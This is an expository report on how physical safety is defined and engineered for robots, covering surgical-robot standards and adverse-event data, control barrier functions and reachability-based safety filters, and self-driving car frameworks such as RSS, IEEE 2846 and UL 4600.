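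Safety also depends on who is watching the robot. Under IEC 60601-1, one way to control the risk of trapping someone is to have the operator watch the moving equipment and keep a control activated. In keyhole surgery, the surgeon must concentrate on the camera view from inside the patient and cannot watch the arms outside, so the surgical standard allows an assistant surgeon or a nurse to watch them and react to danger. Unlike a factory light curtain, this arrangement depends on someone's attention, and it fails if each person thinks another is watching.

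### Weighing risk against benefit

IEC 60601-1 relies on ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The procedure in ISO 14971 largely matches the one in ISO 12100. However, if a risk remains too high and no practicable measure would lower it, a medical manufacturer may examine whether the benefits of the intended use outweigh that risk. ISO 12100 has no step that lets benefits justify such a risk.

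With R for the remaining risk, T for the highest tolerable risk and B for the benefit, the two rules look roughly like this:

machinery: accept if R ≤ T

medical device: accept if R ≤ T, or if no practicable measure would lower R and B outweighs R

B and R have no common unit, so the second line is not strictly mathematical. ISO 14971 leaves it to the manufacturer to argue from clinical data and published literature that the benefit is large enough.

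A factory machine that killed 1 in 100 people it touched could never go on sale. But if a disease kills 10 in 100 patients within a year, a robotic operation that cures it but kills 1 in 100 cuts their risk of death by nine tenths. The case for the robot would be weaker if surgeons could do the same operation by hand and lose only 1 patient in 200, because a device's benefit depends on the alternatives.

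The surgical standard permits such a trade by allowing a smaller electrical safety margin so that patients can avoid a large incision. IEC 60601-1 requires gaps of several millimetres between parts that conduct electricity. Chinzei explains that instruments built to that rule could be too thick for keyhole surgery, so the surgical standard lets a manufacturer use smaller gaps if its risk management supports them.

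In the dispute over ISO 12100, France wanted designers to keep making practicable improvements even after a risk had become tolerable. European law on medical devices also requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, but only if this does not worsen the balance of benefit and risk. Medicine needs that qualification because blunting a surgeon's blade, for example, would lower one risk but ruin the operation.

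This reasoning is also acceptable in a hospital because the patient, who bears most of the risk, is the one who benefits and has normally agreed to the operation after hearing what might go wrong. The surgeon and the hospital are responsible for obtaining that consent, so the manufacturer cannot establish it in its risk file. Neither condition holds for a worker who walks past a robot arm, because the employer gets most of the benefit and taking a job does not amount to consenting to injury.

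### When stopping can injure

In most emergencies, a factory arm can simply stop and then cut power to its motors. This is much less useful when a robot is holding an instrument inside a patient. If a gripper holding a blood vessel closed loses power and opens, the patient bleeds. If the arm instead locks in place and the patient moves, the instrument may tear the surrounding tissue. Even a gentle stop leaves the patient partway through an operation.

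The surgical standard therefore distinguishes an emergency stop from a "protective stop" designed for surgical equipment, and lists the differences in an annex table. SIST's text defines the protective stop as an interruption that ends motion to control a risk but leaves the system able to help resume the operation. Either a person or the software can trigger it. The manufacturer can also link it to the instruments' energy supply, so that an electrically heated blade doesn't keep burning deeper into one spot after the arm stops.

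Another annex gives equations for the whole system's stopping time and the minimum distances that follow from it. Factory designers use the same kind of calculation to place a light curtain. So the surgical experts kept the industrial approach to arms that might hit the staff, but changed what a stop has to preserve for the patient.

A surgical robot cannot always resume after a malfunction. *When the Robot Malfunctions*, from AORN, an American association of operating-room nurses, tells teams to open and count the basic instruments for open surgery before every robotic operation, so that they can switch without delay. The fallback state in surgery thus includes a surgeon, a nurse and a tray of instruments. A robot alone in a kitchen with a child has no such team to take over, so a safe way to fail in one setting may be useless in another.

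### What American hospitals and manufacturers reported

Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, analysed 10,624 reports about surgical robots and their instruments that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received from 2000 to 2013. Manufacturers and hospitals must by law report certain events to the FDA, and others can report voluntarily. The team searched the FDA's database and used software to help classify the written descriptions. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions.

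The reports of deaths and injuries came to about 83 per 100,000 procedures, and that rate stayed fairly steady as robotic surgery grew. It was higher in heart, chest, head and neck surgery than in gynaecology and urology, where surgeons used robots most. Harder operations and sicker patients could explain some of the difference.

Few of the common malfunctions resemble a factory robot's arm striking a worker. In 14.7% of the reports, burnt or broken pieces of an instrument fell into the patient. Instruments arced electrically in 10.5%, and moved or acted in unintended ways in 8.6%. The arcing supports Chinzei's point that devices that are safe alone can be hazardous together. High-frequency current from an electrical cutting tool can leak into a neighbouring instrument without a direct connection, or disturb the robot's controls.

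In about one in ten reports, surgical teams had to interrupt the procedure to restart the system, reschedule the operation or, most often (7.3% of all reports), switch to another technique. An industrial count of injuries from moving parts would miss most of these cases. Under essential performance, they belong in the safety record because a patient under anaesthetic depends on the operation continuing.

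The figures cannot establish how dangerous the robots were. Hospitals and surgeons fail to report many events, some reports contain little detail, and nobody verifies every report. A report of a death during robotic surgery does not show that the robot caused it, since the patient might also have died in a conventional operation. Malfunction counts also rise when a manufacturer starts reporting a type of fault it previously omitted. Weighing the robots' benefits against their risks requires knowing how the same patients would have fared without them, but the database has no comparison group to show this.

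### An autonomous operation on eight gallbladders

Almost all of this assumes that a surgeon is steering or at least supervising. Chinzei says that the surgical standard contains no requirements specific to autonomy because the field needed more experience before making any mandatory. In 2017, IEC published a non-mandatory technical report on autonomy in medical equipment, which cautions that more autonomy does not necessarily mean more risk. According to Chinzei, the report also finds that autonomy adds no new hazards but can create new ways for hazardous situations to arise, for instance when an operator with little to do loses track of what the machine is doing.

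In *SRT-H*, a team led from Johns Hopkins University (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a robot that worked without a surgeon steering it. The test covered one stage of gallbladder removal, clipping and then cutting the duct and artery that lead to the gallbladder. The system learned from recordings of people doing the same work on pig organs. One neural network used the camera images to choose the next instruction in ordinary language, including corrections when something had gone wrong. A second network turned that instruction and the images into instrument movements.

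The team tested the system on eight pig gallbladders that were not in its training data. It completed all 17 steps on each one without human help. The result is impressive because soft tissue varies from one animal to the next and deforms when an instrument pulls it. The robot also corrected some of its own mistakes, which a machine repeating a programmed path could not have done.

But the trial counted a procedure as successful if the robot finished the steps. The organs were outside the body, so they did not bleed or move with breathing, and there was no patient who could develop a bile leak three days later. A procedure could still count as a success if the robot made a poor first grasp and corrected it, though in a living patient that grasp might have torn tissue. The trial also left out the earlier work of freeing the duct and artery from the surrounding tissue, when a surgeon can mistake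 one structure for another.

Eight organs are too few to show much about rare failures. A robot that failed 31% of the time would still succeed eight times in a row about one time in twenty. If a hospital would accept serious injuries in no more than 3 of every 1,000 operations, showing with the same statistical confidence that the robot meets that limit would take about 1,000 operations with no serious injuries. The experiment is evidence that a robot can perform the task, but it leaves essential performance in a living patient largely untested.

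### The surgical standard's 2026 revision

A second edition of IEC 80601-2-77 is being drafted. DIN's *IEC/DIS 80601-2-77* (2026) lists a draft from June 2026, open for public comment in Germany until 28 August. ISO's *IEC/DIS 80601-2-77* describes a twelve-week ballot on the draft, which is meant to replace the 2019 edition. That edition was amended in 2023, mainly as part of an update to align many medical standards with changes in the general standard.

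The scope in EVS's *prEN IEC 80601-2-77:2026* (2026) is close to the old one. It still covers the basic safety and essential performance of robotically assisted surgical equipment, but now expressly excludes equipment for radiotherapy, nuclear medicine and measuring radiation doses. It notes that surgeons can use other medical equipment with these systems to plan and visualise an operation while it is under way. The scope does not mention autonomy or artificial intelligence, and the term "robotically assisted" still implies that the machine is an assistant.

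### The knife under factory and surgical rules

The factory separation rule required a gap of about 70 centimetres for the blade passing 20 centimetres from a hand, mostly in case the person walked towards it. An anaesthetised patient whose arm is strapped down will not do that. Setting the patient's speed to zero in the same formula reduces the required gap to a little over 6 centimetres, before adding any margin for error, so the blade may pass. But if the surgeon is operating on that hand, the blade has to touch it, and no separation rule can allow that, whatever numbers are used. The rule on contact forces does not apply either, because it covers only blunt contact.

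The surgical rules cover whether the blade follows the surgeon's commands closely enough, whether the surgeon can see where it is, and what happens to the patient if control or visibility fails. They also cover whether the operation's benefit justifies the remaining risk. A cut that would be treatment in the right place is therefore harm if a delayed image leads the surgeon to make it one centimetre away.

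A nurse in the operating theatre has agreed to work near the robot, but the operation does nothing for her health, and any cut to her hand is an injury. Her position is close to the factory worker's, except that the theatre has no fence and no room for a 70-centimetre gap. She relies on slow robot arms, a quick stop, her training and a colleague who is watching. The surgical standard covers collisions with staff, but Chinzei places a robot outside the standard if it only hands the scalpel to the surgeon and never touches the patient.

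The surgical rule, in turn, does not work in a factory. The worker clearing a jam from the meat-trimming station gets no benefit from being cut, so nothing offsets the risk to him, and the designer must still keep the blade away from his hand.

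## Safety as a set of states to avoid, 2005 to 2025

Control engineers, who design the software that steers machines, define safety as always keeping a robot out of an unsafe set, the states of the robot and its surroundings that must never occur. The definition doesn't specify the kind of robot or its job. Sinha and colleagues say that roboticists have traditionally used "physical safety" in this sense, and they credit the definition's concise form with decades of progress on cars, drones, legged robots and spacecraft.

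*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to two fields. In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo worked out the conditions under which a moving system never leaves a given set of states. In 1977 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced "safety" as a property of programs, roughly that bad things do not happen. Computer scientists contrast it with "liveness", which means that good things eventually happen. A robot that never moves may be safe in this sense but have no liveness.

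### State, disturbance and the point of no return

The state x is a list of numbers sufficient to predict what the robot and its surroundings will do next. For a drone it might hold the position and velocity. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, write the dynamics, the rule that turns one state into the next, as

x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, d_k)

Here k counts time steps and u is the robot's action, such as the torque of each motor. The disturbance d covers whatever the model cannot predict, including wind, worn motors and errors in the model. The designer assumes that d always stays within a bounded set D, such as gusts of up to 10 metres per second.

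A designer can always write a model of this form by letting d take any value. But anything can happen next in such a model, so it supports no guarantee. The guarantee depends on a bound on d, and it no longer holds if a gust exceeds that bound.

With F as the unsafe set, the robot is safe if

x_k ∉ F for every future step k and every disturbance in D.

A robot can be outside F and already be unable to avoid entering it. A drone flying fast towards a wall one metre away has hit nothing, but it may be too late for it to stop or turn. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action that breaks no rule now can make failure unavoidable later. Engineers therefore work with a larger set, which contains F and every state from which the worst disturbance can force the robot into F whatever the robot does. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017),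 in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, call it the effective unsafe set.

Engineers cannot check infinitely many future steps one at a time, so they look for a set of states outside F in which the robot always has an action that keeps it in the set, whatever the disturbance. If the robot starts in such a set and always takes such an action, it stays safe forever, and the software only has to check one step ahead.

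It is usually easy to find a safe set, but hard to find the largest one, which restricts the robot least. A robot that stands still where nothing else moves will never hit anything, but Hsu and colleagues note that customers may return it. They also recall prototype self-driving cars that failed to merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead.

### A game against the worst disturbance

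Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes that largest set. Sinha and colleagues cite a version that Ian Mitchell, Alexandre Bayen and Claire Tomlin published in 2005, which builds on the theory of pursuit games from the 1950s. The method treats safety as a game in which one player chooses the robot's actions to keep it out of the unsafe set and an imaginary opponent chooses the disturbance to push the robot into that set.

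Bansal and colleagues illustrate the game with two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart. The unsafe set contains every arrangement in which they are closer than that. The first player steers one aircraft and the opponent steers the other. Solving the game gives the set of positions and headings from which the opponent can force a violation.

To solve the game, a computer first needs a margin g(x), which is positive outside the unsafe set and negative inside it. The distance to the set will do. It then works backwards from the end of the period under study:

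V_k(x) = min { g(x), max_u min_d V_{k+1}(f(x, u, d)) }

At the last step, V equals g. One step earlier, the computer tries each action u, finds the disturbance d that makes its result worst, and keeps the action whose worst result is best. It then records the smaller of that result and the present margin. After enough steps, V(x) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if both players play perfectly from x. States with V below zero form the effective unsafe set, and for all other states the calculation also gives an action that keeps the robot safe.

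The opponent moves second and can respond to each action. Wind does not respond to a drone, but Bansal and colleagues explain that one of the possible gusts will be the worst one for whatever action the drone chose.

This strong guarantee requires a lot of computation. The classical method stores V on a grid. With 100 values for each variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points and six need a trillion. An arm with seven joints has 14 variables, a position and a speed for each joint, and would need 10²⁸ points even without modeling any nearby person or object. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous variables, and *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) still identifies the computation required for the grid as the reason the classical method is limited to small systems. Neural networks can approximate V for larger systems, but a filter built on such an approximation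 has no guarantee unless someone verifies it separately.

### Barrier functions and the safety filter

A control barrier function avoids solving the whole game. The designer looks for a function h(x) that is positive inside some safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. That set may be smaller than the largest possible one. The robot must then choose its actions so that

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as a constant times h. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and on the edge it may not fall at all, which is Nagumo's condition. Ames and colleagues add that if noise pushes the robot slightly outside the set, the same inequality drives it back.

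The difficulty is finding h. Ames and colleagues give a method that starts from an emergency manoeuvre, such as braking hard. For each state, the designer works out what would happen if the manoeuvre began there and sets h to the smallest margin along the way.

Both V and h can serve as the basis of a safety filter, a component that checks each action before the motors carry it out and changes the action if it could lead into the unsafe set. With V, the simplest filter lets every action through until one would make V negative, then switches to the best escape action. Such abrupt switching can make the robot jerk back and forth at the edge. With h, the filter picks the permitted action closest to the one requested:

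minimise ‖u − u_requested‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

The filter is attractive for a general-purpose robot because it needs no knowledge of the task. Hsu and colleagues show that a perfect filter would block only actions that would take the robot out of the largest safe set, so one team could build the filter while another trained the robot to cook or clean. They also say that computing the perfect filter is infeasible for most useful robots. In practice, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a filter also needs up-to-date estimates of the state, a corrective action that the robot can perform, and a fallback for when the optimisation finds no solution.

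### A robot closing on a person

Suppose a robot moves at speed v straight towards a person who is standing still, p metres away. It can brake at b = 2 metres per second squared, and the unsafe set is contact, p ≤ 0. Stopping takes v²/2b metres, which is 0.25 metres from a speed of 1 metre per second. Taking hard braking as the emergency manoeuvre gives the barrier function

h = p − v²/2b

At a gap of 20 centimetres the robot has touched nobody, but h is −0.05, and a collision is certain.

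The inequality becomes a limit on acceleration. The gap shrinks at rate v, and accelerating at u lengthens the stopping distance at rate vu/b, so dh/dt = −v − vu/b. With α(h) equal to h per second, the filter has to keep u at or below b(h/v − 1). At 1 metre per second, that gives:

| Gap (m) | h (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 2.00 | 2, speeding up |
| 1.25 | 1.00 | 0, holding speed |
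| 0.75 | 0.50 | −1, braking at half strength |
| 0.25 | 0.00 | −2, braking fully |

If the robot's policy, the software that picks its actions, outputs a command to hold speed when the gap is 0.75 metres, the filter replaces the command with gentle braking.

Now suppose the brakes respond after a delay T of 0.1 seconds. The robot travels another 10 centimetres in that time, so it needs 0.35 metres. If the person may also walk towards it at up to w = 1.6 metres per second, the disturbance covers another 0.96 metres during the 0.6 seconds that the robot takes to react and stop. The barrier function is then

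h = p − vT − v²/2b − w(T + v/b)

and the robot has to start braking at 1.31 metres. These are the main terms of ISO's protective separation distance, without its allowances for sensor error. The factory rule is therefore one instance of the formal definition, with a walking worker as the bounded disturbance.

When the person is moving, the designer also has to decide which contact counts as unsafe, and the algebra cannot settle this. After the robot has stopped, the person may keep walking and bump into it, which braking cannot prevent. If all contact is unsafe, a robot that can only brake has no safe state near a person who might keep walking. The designer therefore has to redefine the unsafe set as contact while the robot is moving. That definition is sensible for a padded robot base but less so for a robot holding a knife upright.

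Nothing in this calculation depends on what the robot is holding. The state consists of p and v, so a robot carrying a knife and a robot carrying a sponge get the same h and brake at the same point. To separate them, the designer has to add the held object o to the state and give each object a clearance c(o):

h = p − c(o) − vT − v²/2b − w(T + v/b)

If the clearance is half a metre for a knife and zero for a sponge, the robot starts braking at 1.81 metres with the knife and at 1.31 metres with the sponge. The new variable is easy to add to the mathematics, but someone had to choose the half metre, and a camera has to identify the object. Hsu and colleagues let the disturbance include errors of perception as well as of motion. But if a worst-case bound allowed the camera to mistake any object for any other, the robot would have to keep the half-metre clearance even when holding a sponge.

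### Allowing a small chance of failure

A worst-case guarantee needs a hard limit on the disturbance, and some disturbances have no believable limit. Engineers can instead assign probabilities to them and impose a chance constraint:

P(x_k ∉ F for every future step k) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the chance of failure that the designer accepts. Hsu and colleagues consider this suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner, whose occasional failures do limited harm. They are more doubtful about driving, because rare and extreme events can slip through a statistical assessment even when handling them properly is crucial.

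Designers sometimes apply the constraint to each time step separately, which is much weaker than it looks. Suppose a robot makes 50 decisions a second, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure. In an hour it makes 180,000 decisions, and the chance of at least one failure is about 16%.

A chance constraint also counts every failure as equally bad. Suppose the limit on contact force is 280 newtons and a robot may exceed it in 1% of runs. A robot that reaches 300 newtons in those runs and a robot that reaches 3,000 both pass, although the second could break bones. Tail-risk measures account for how bad the worst outcomes are. Conditional value at risk, for example, is the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. For the worst 1%, it is 300 newtons for the first robot and 3,000 for the second.

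A tail-risk measure brings the formal definition closer to the standards, which define risk by both probability and severity. A set of unsafe states alone includes neither, and a chance constraint adds only probability. But a tail-risk measure is hard to apply because the designer needs data on very rare events and a common scale for injuries, as with any single numerical measure of safety.

### The air-hockey experiment

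*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) added a constraint layer to Octo, an openly available policy that other researchers had trained on recordings of many robots and tasks. The policy played air hockey, using a robot arm to push a mallet across a table and hit a puck into a goal. The physical set-up came from *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024), which used a seven-joint KUKA arm.

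The team fine-tuned Octo on examples of an expert program playing the game, in simulation and on the real table. Octo received an instruction in words, a picture of the goal, the arm's joint positions and speeds, and the puck's position and speed. It produced a velocity for the mallet, which ordinary software converted into joint velocities. The constraint layer, ATACOM, adjusted the joint velocities before they reached the motors. For comparison, the team ran Octo without the layer.

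ATACOM works much like a barrier function. It writes each constraint as k(s) ≤ 0, where s is the state, and adds a slack variable μ that measures the room left, so that k(s) + μ = 0. The solutions to this equation form a surface. ATACOM converts every requested motion into one along this surface, so the remaining room can shrink towards zero but not below it. Liu and colleagues show that the resulting condition closely resembles the barrier inequality. The main practical difference is that ATACOM calculates the adjusted action directly, without solving an optimisation problem each time.

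With the layer, Octo kept to the constraints at every stage of training that the team tested. Without it, Octo broke them badly, and its violations grew as training went on, even though it was learning to imitate an expert's safe examples. Octo also scored more often with the layer than without it. Tölle and colleagues had not used ATACOM to produce the training examples, so the policy had no practice in working with the layer.

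The result is good evidence that one can add such a layer to a policy trained for many tasks without retraining the policy for safety. It is much weaker evidence about safety across many tasks, because the team tested only one task and had specially prepared Octo for it.

People also had to supply a lot by hand. The method needs the state, a model of how the arm responds to commands, and constraints written as smooth functions. Liu and colleagues list 21 constraints for their simulated version of the game. Fourteen keep the seven joints within their ranges, two limit the height of the mallet, three keep it off the edges of the table, and two keep the elbow and shoulder from hitting the table. All 21 are geometric. None would stop the arm from hitting a hand resting on the table, and most would be meaningless in a kitchen.

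Liu and colleagues also showed how the guarantee weakens when its assumptions fail. In simulation with an accurate model of the arm, air-hockey training runs still broke a constraint 0.1% of the time, mainly because the software issued only 50 commands a second and the arm did not follow them exactly. Violations were generally more common when the model overstated how fast the arm could move. A separate simulation was closer to a busy family kitchen than air hockey is. A simple robot had to cross a space with ten obstacles that circled at up to one and a half times its top speed. It succeeded 87% of the time when it knew their exact velocities, but only 24% when it treated them as stationary at each moment.

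Tölle and colleagues argue that their requirements are reasonable, because most robot arms behave predictably and practitioners usually know what their robots must not do. They concede that it can be hard to write down every constraint for a scene, and that finding a concept of safety that applies across robots, places and tasks remains an open question. A later version of the method, in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still imposes joint limits, table boundaries and minimum heights on the simulated game.

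### How general the definition is

This form of definition fits every robot considered so far. For a factory arm, the unsafe set could be any contact force above the limit for that part of the body. For an exoskeleton, contact is allowed and the unsafe set is any bend of the knee past its natural range. For a surgical robot, it could be any position of the instrument tip more than a millimetre from where the surgeon sent it. The form also covers cases where stopping the robot can injure a patient, provided the state includes the patient's bleeding.

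The medical practice of weighing risk against benefit fits this definition less well, because a state in the unsafe set stays forbidden however much good it would do. A designer could shrink the set for a patient who has no other treatment, but would have to weigh the benefit before running the calculation.

The formal definition applies only after someone has decided which risks are unacceptable, and most disagreement is about that decision. Ames and colleagues call a system safe only "with respect to" a set of states. Two manufacturers could prove that their kitchen robots are safe, one with a clearance of 5 centimetres around a knife and the other with 50, and both proofs would be correct.

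It is also doubtful that anyone could write down the set for a robot that does many jobs. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list all the common-sense constraints such a robot should respect, and extremely difficult to define a state that captures both the physics of a scene and the meaning of the objects in it. The robot must be able to sense the state as well. In their example, a robot without a sense of smell cannot tell that the milk it is serving has spoiled, so it could not follow a rule against serving spoiled milk.

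A defender of the formal definition can correctly reply that anything relevant to safety can be part of the state, including the task, the user's wishes and the age of the milk. But allowing the state to include anything makes the definition broader without making it more informative, as does allowing a disturbance to be anything. The main difficulty becomes describing the set of states to avoid rather than proving that the robot stays out of it, which is why some researchers now try to learn the set from images or language.

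Putting the task into the state also gives up some of the filter's main attraction, which is that it works without information about the task. That is possible only if the same states are unsafe in every task. A filter for the robot that buys eggs and makes omelettes needs the current task as an input, and somebody has to extend the filter whenever the robot takes on a new kind of work. Road vehicles largely avoid this problem because a collision is unsafe on every trip, so engineers could write a distance rule for them without considering the destination.

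## Self-driving vehicles: safety under stated assumptions, 2017 to 2026

A self-driving car has one task, but it drives among people it does not control. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car on a motorway surrounded by other cars. It cannot stop one of them from swerving into it, and a rule against ever being in that position would mean never driving on a motorway in traffic. If the disturbance in a worst-case calculation includes everything other drivers could physically do, the surrounded car has no safe state. Designers therefore had to specify which behaviour by other drivers the car must be ready for and which they could assume would not happen.

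### Never causing a crash

Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues at Mobileye, a driving-technology company, proposed a definition of safety called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Under RSS, a car is safe if it never causes a crash, given stated bounds on what other road users do. The idea comes from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could hurt others. A careful driver prepares for reasonable mistakes by others, such as sudden braking, but not for every conceivable one.

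Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) expresses five common-sense driving rules mathematically. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must be careful where visibility is limited, and it must avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted engineers to be able to prove that a car follows the rules, partly because they thought showing a death rate one-thousandth that of human drivers would take 30 billion miles of driving.

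The rule against hitting another car from behind gives a minimum following distance:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_own − v_f² / 2b_front

- d_min is the smallest safe gap. If the formula gives a negative number, the gap is zero.
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most that the rear car might accelerate during that time.
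- b_own is the least braking that the rear car will apply once it responds.
- b_front is the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and might accelerate at 3 metres per second squared in that time. It assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 8. The gap then depends heavily on how much braking the rear car can count on from itself:

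| Distance (m) | Own braking 4 m/s² | Own braking 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car, while responding | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Rear car, while braking | 57.8 | 38.5 |
| Front car, while braking | −25.0 | −25.0 |
| Minimum gap | 43.2 | 23.9 |

When the gap falls below d_min, the rear car must make what RSS calls the proper response. Once its response time is over, it brakes at b_own or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof starts at a moment when the gap is safe. If the gap later becomes unsafe, the formula ensures that the proper response prevents a collision and leaves the car either at a safe distance or stopped, and the same reasoning applies from then on. A car can also calculate its permitted acceleration separately for each vehicle around it and obey the strictest limit, which keeps the calculation manageable in traffic. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports that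 a theorem-proving program checked the rule for cars in line with each other and confirmed that no collisions occur in the model.

The proof covers only drivers who stay within the assumed bounds. If the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, a rear car that relied on the 43-metre gap and responded as slowly as the rule allows would hit it at about 6 metres per second. The designer could assume harder braking, but this would widen the gap. If the front car could stop instantly, the rear car would need 68 metres, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set these values, because each one trades caution against usefulness.

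Regulators would also be deciding what counts as reasonable driving. RSS permits assertive driving but forbids aggressive driving, and *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that the line between the two depends on what a particular society accepts. Even a rear-end crash can be the front driver's fault, for instance if that driver suddenly reverses at speed into a parking space.

RSS is also narrower than the definition in Guide 51, because only crashes that the car itself causes violate RSS. Passengers can be hurt just as badly when another driver causes the crash, so a car could satisfy RSS and still expose them to considerable risk on a road full of bad drivers.

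### Common assumptions without common numbers

IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets a minimum list of assumptions about other road users that designers must consider in given scenarios. It came out in April 2022, according to the working group's own page, IEEE's *WG*. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) contrasts two approaches to what a car may assume. A designer could allow for someone suddenly jumping sideways into the road, or could use experience to decide what is reasonably foreseeable. The working group chose the second approach.

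The standard does not require designers to use RSS or any other particular model, and it does not set values for the assumptions. It can require the designer of a following car to assume a limit on how hard the car ahead brakes without specifying whether that limit is 6 or 8 metres per second squared. In the example above, with the following car braking at 4 metres per second squared, those limits give gaps of about 35 and 43 metres. IEEE later wrote a guide, *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior*, on how to find values for a particular type of scenario and road.

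IEEE 2846 leaves the numbers open, which is sensible because cars brake differently on ice and drivers behave differently from place to place. But as a result, a regulator learns little about how cautious a car is from knowing that it conforms. The standard is still useful because the regulator can ask two companies for the same list of numbers and see where they disagree.

### Hazards without a fault

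ISO 26262, the main standard for the electronics and software in road vehicles, covers harm caused by malfunctions. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out its implicit assumption that a system will be safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. That assumption works reasonably well for brakes but less well for software that decides when to change lanes, because a car with no broken part and no bug can still make a bad decision.

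ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without any fault. They can come from a specification that omits a situation the designers did not think of, or from a technical limit, such as a sensor that cannot detect what is behind a parked lorry. A triggering condition then turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour. Koopman and Widen give the example of a car whose training data contained too few people in yellow clothing. Even with every component working, the car might fail to recognise a construction worker directing traffic, or even to identify the worker as a person.

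Under ISO 21448, developers look for hazardous situations they do not yet know about and reduce their number until the remaining risk is acceptable. Koopman and Widen doubt that developers can always finish this search before release, because there may be many hazards that are each very rare. Suppose there are 1,000 such hazards and a car meets each one once in 100 million miles on average. The car will meet one of them about every 100,000 miles. A million miles of testing would turn up about ten, and fixing all ten would remove only about 1% of the risk.

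### Where the car may drive

Designers can shorten the search by limiting where the car operates. ISO 21448 defines a system's operational design domain as the specific conditions under which it is designed to function. The domain might include dry city streets by day and night but exclude motorways and snow. It serves much the same purpose as the "limits of the machine" in ISO 12100.

A human driver can notice when the weather has become too bad and act on it, but a driverless car has to recognise this itself. Koopman and Widen therefore argue that a definition of safety which applies only inside the domain is inadequate. The car should refuse to start a trip that would take it outside the domain, and it should respond acceptably if something unexpected, such as a sudden downpour, puts it outside during a trip. Recognising the limit can be harder than stopping, especially when the designers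 did not anticipate the condition that puts the car outside the domain.

The company running a fleet can also shrink the domain. According to *Data*, an article on a Tucson news site, the robotaxi company Waymo paused its motorway service in Phoenix and other cities in May 2026 to improve how it operated around construction sites.

### The safety case

UL 4600, a 2020 standard for autonomous vehicles, calls for the developer to provide a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer might claim that a robotaxi is safe on the streets of one city at night. That claim would depend on narrower ones, such as that the car detects pedestrians in dark clothing early enough to stop. Test results could support the narrower claim, but the developer would also have to explain why the test conditions resemble those on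 the streets. A reviewer can then challenge a particular step in the argument.

UL 4600 counts damage to property and the environment and injury to animals as losses, and it encourages developers to add up the risks of the whole vehicle. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require this, so many individually acceptable risks could add up to a large one. UL 4600 also requires developers to keep monitoring safety after release, but it lets them define "safe" in the safety case. This flexibility suits a new technology, though a developer could choose a weak definition and then meet it.

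Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a version of its software is safe enough to release. It uses crash statistics as a check afterwards, and says they are not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable.

### Is a low average risk enough?

A popular criterion for self-driving cars is positive risk balance, meaning the cars cause less harm overall than human drivers would. Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, think this criterion is too weak. Koopman originated UL 4600, according to the biography in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

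In one case, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but also hit the pedestrian. After stopping, the robotaxi lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over, dragging the person underneath it. Pulling over is normally cautious, but here it added to the danger because the software had lost the pedestrian's location.

Other cases involve no collision. Emergency services in San Francisco reported at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with their work, and the fire department later raised the count to 74. None definitively harmed anyone. But a robotaxi that stops in its lane because its software cannot determine what to do may avoid a crash and still delay a fire engine, and crash statistics would not include that delay.

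Average risk can also fall while the risk to one group rises. Koopman and Widen imagine a system that halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. Such a system would pass a test of average risk. If a city had 100 road deaths a year, 20 of them pedestrians, total deaths would fall to 50 but pedestrian deaths would rise to 40. Similarly, a car that rolled through stop signs might reduce rear-end collisions, but its maker would have automated illegal driving.

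Koopman and Widen propose replacing the single threshold with a set of constraints:

average risk: accept if R_car ≤ R_human

Koopman and Widen: accept if the safety case shows that C₁, C₂, …, C_n all hold

The constraints come from the people the system might affect. One constraint would usually be low total risk. Others could limit the risk that pedestrians face, require the car to obey traffic law, or make it leave the lane when a fire engine approaches with its siren on. Losses would include harm to society, such as delays to emergency services. Koopman and Widen also remove the reference to a given environment from the definition of a safety case, so a developer could not ignore what happens when the car leaves its domain.

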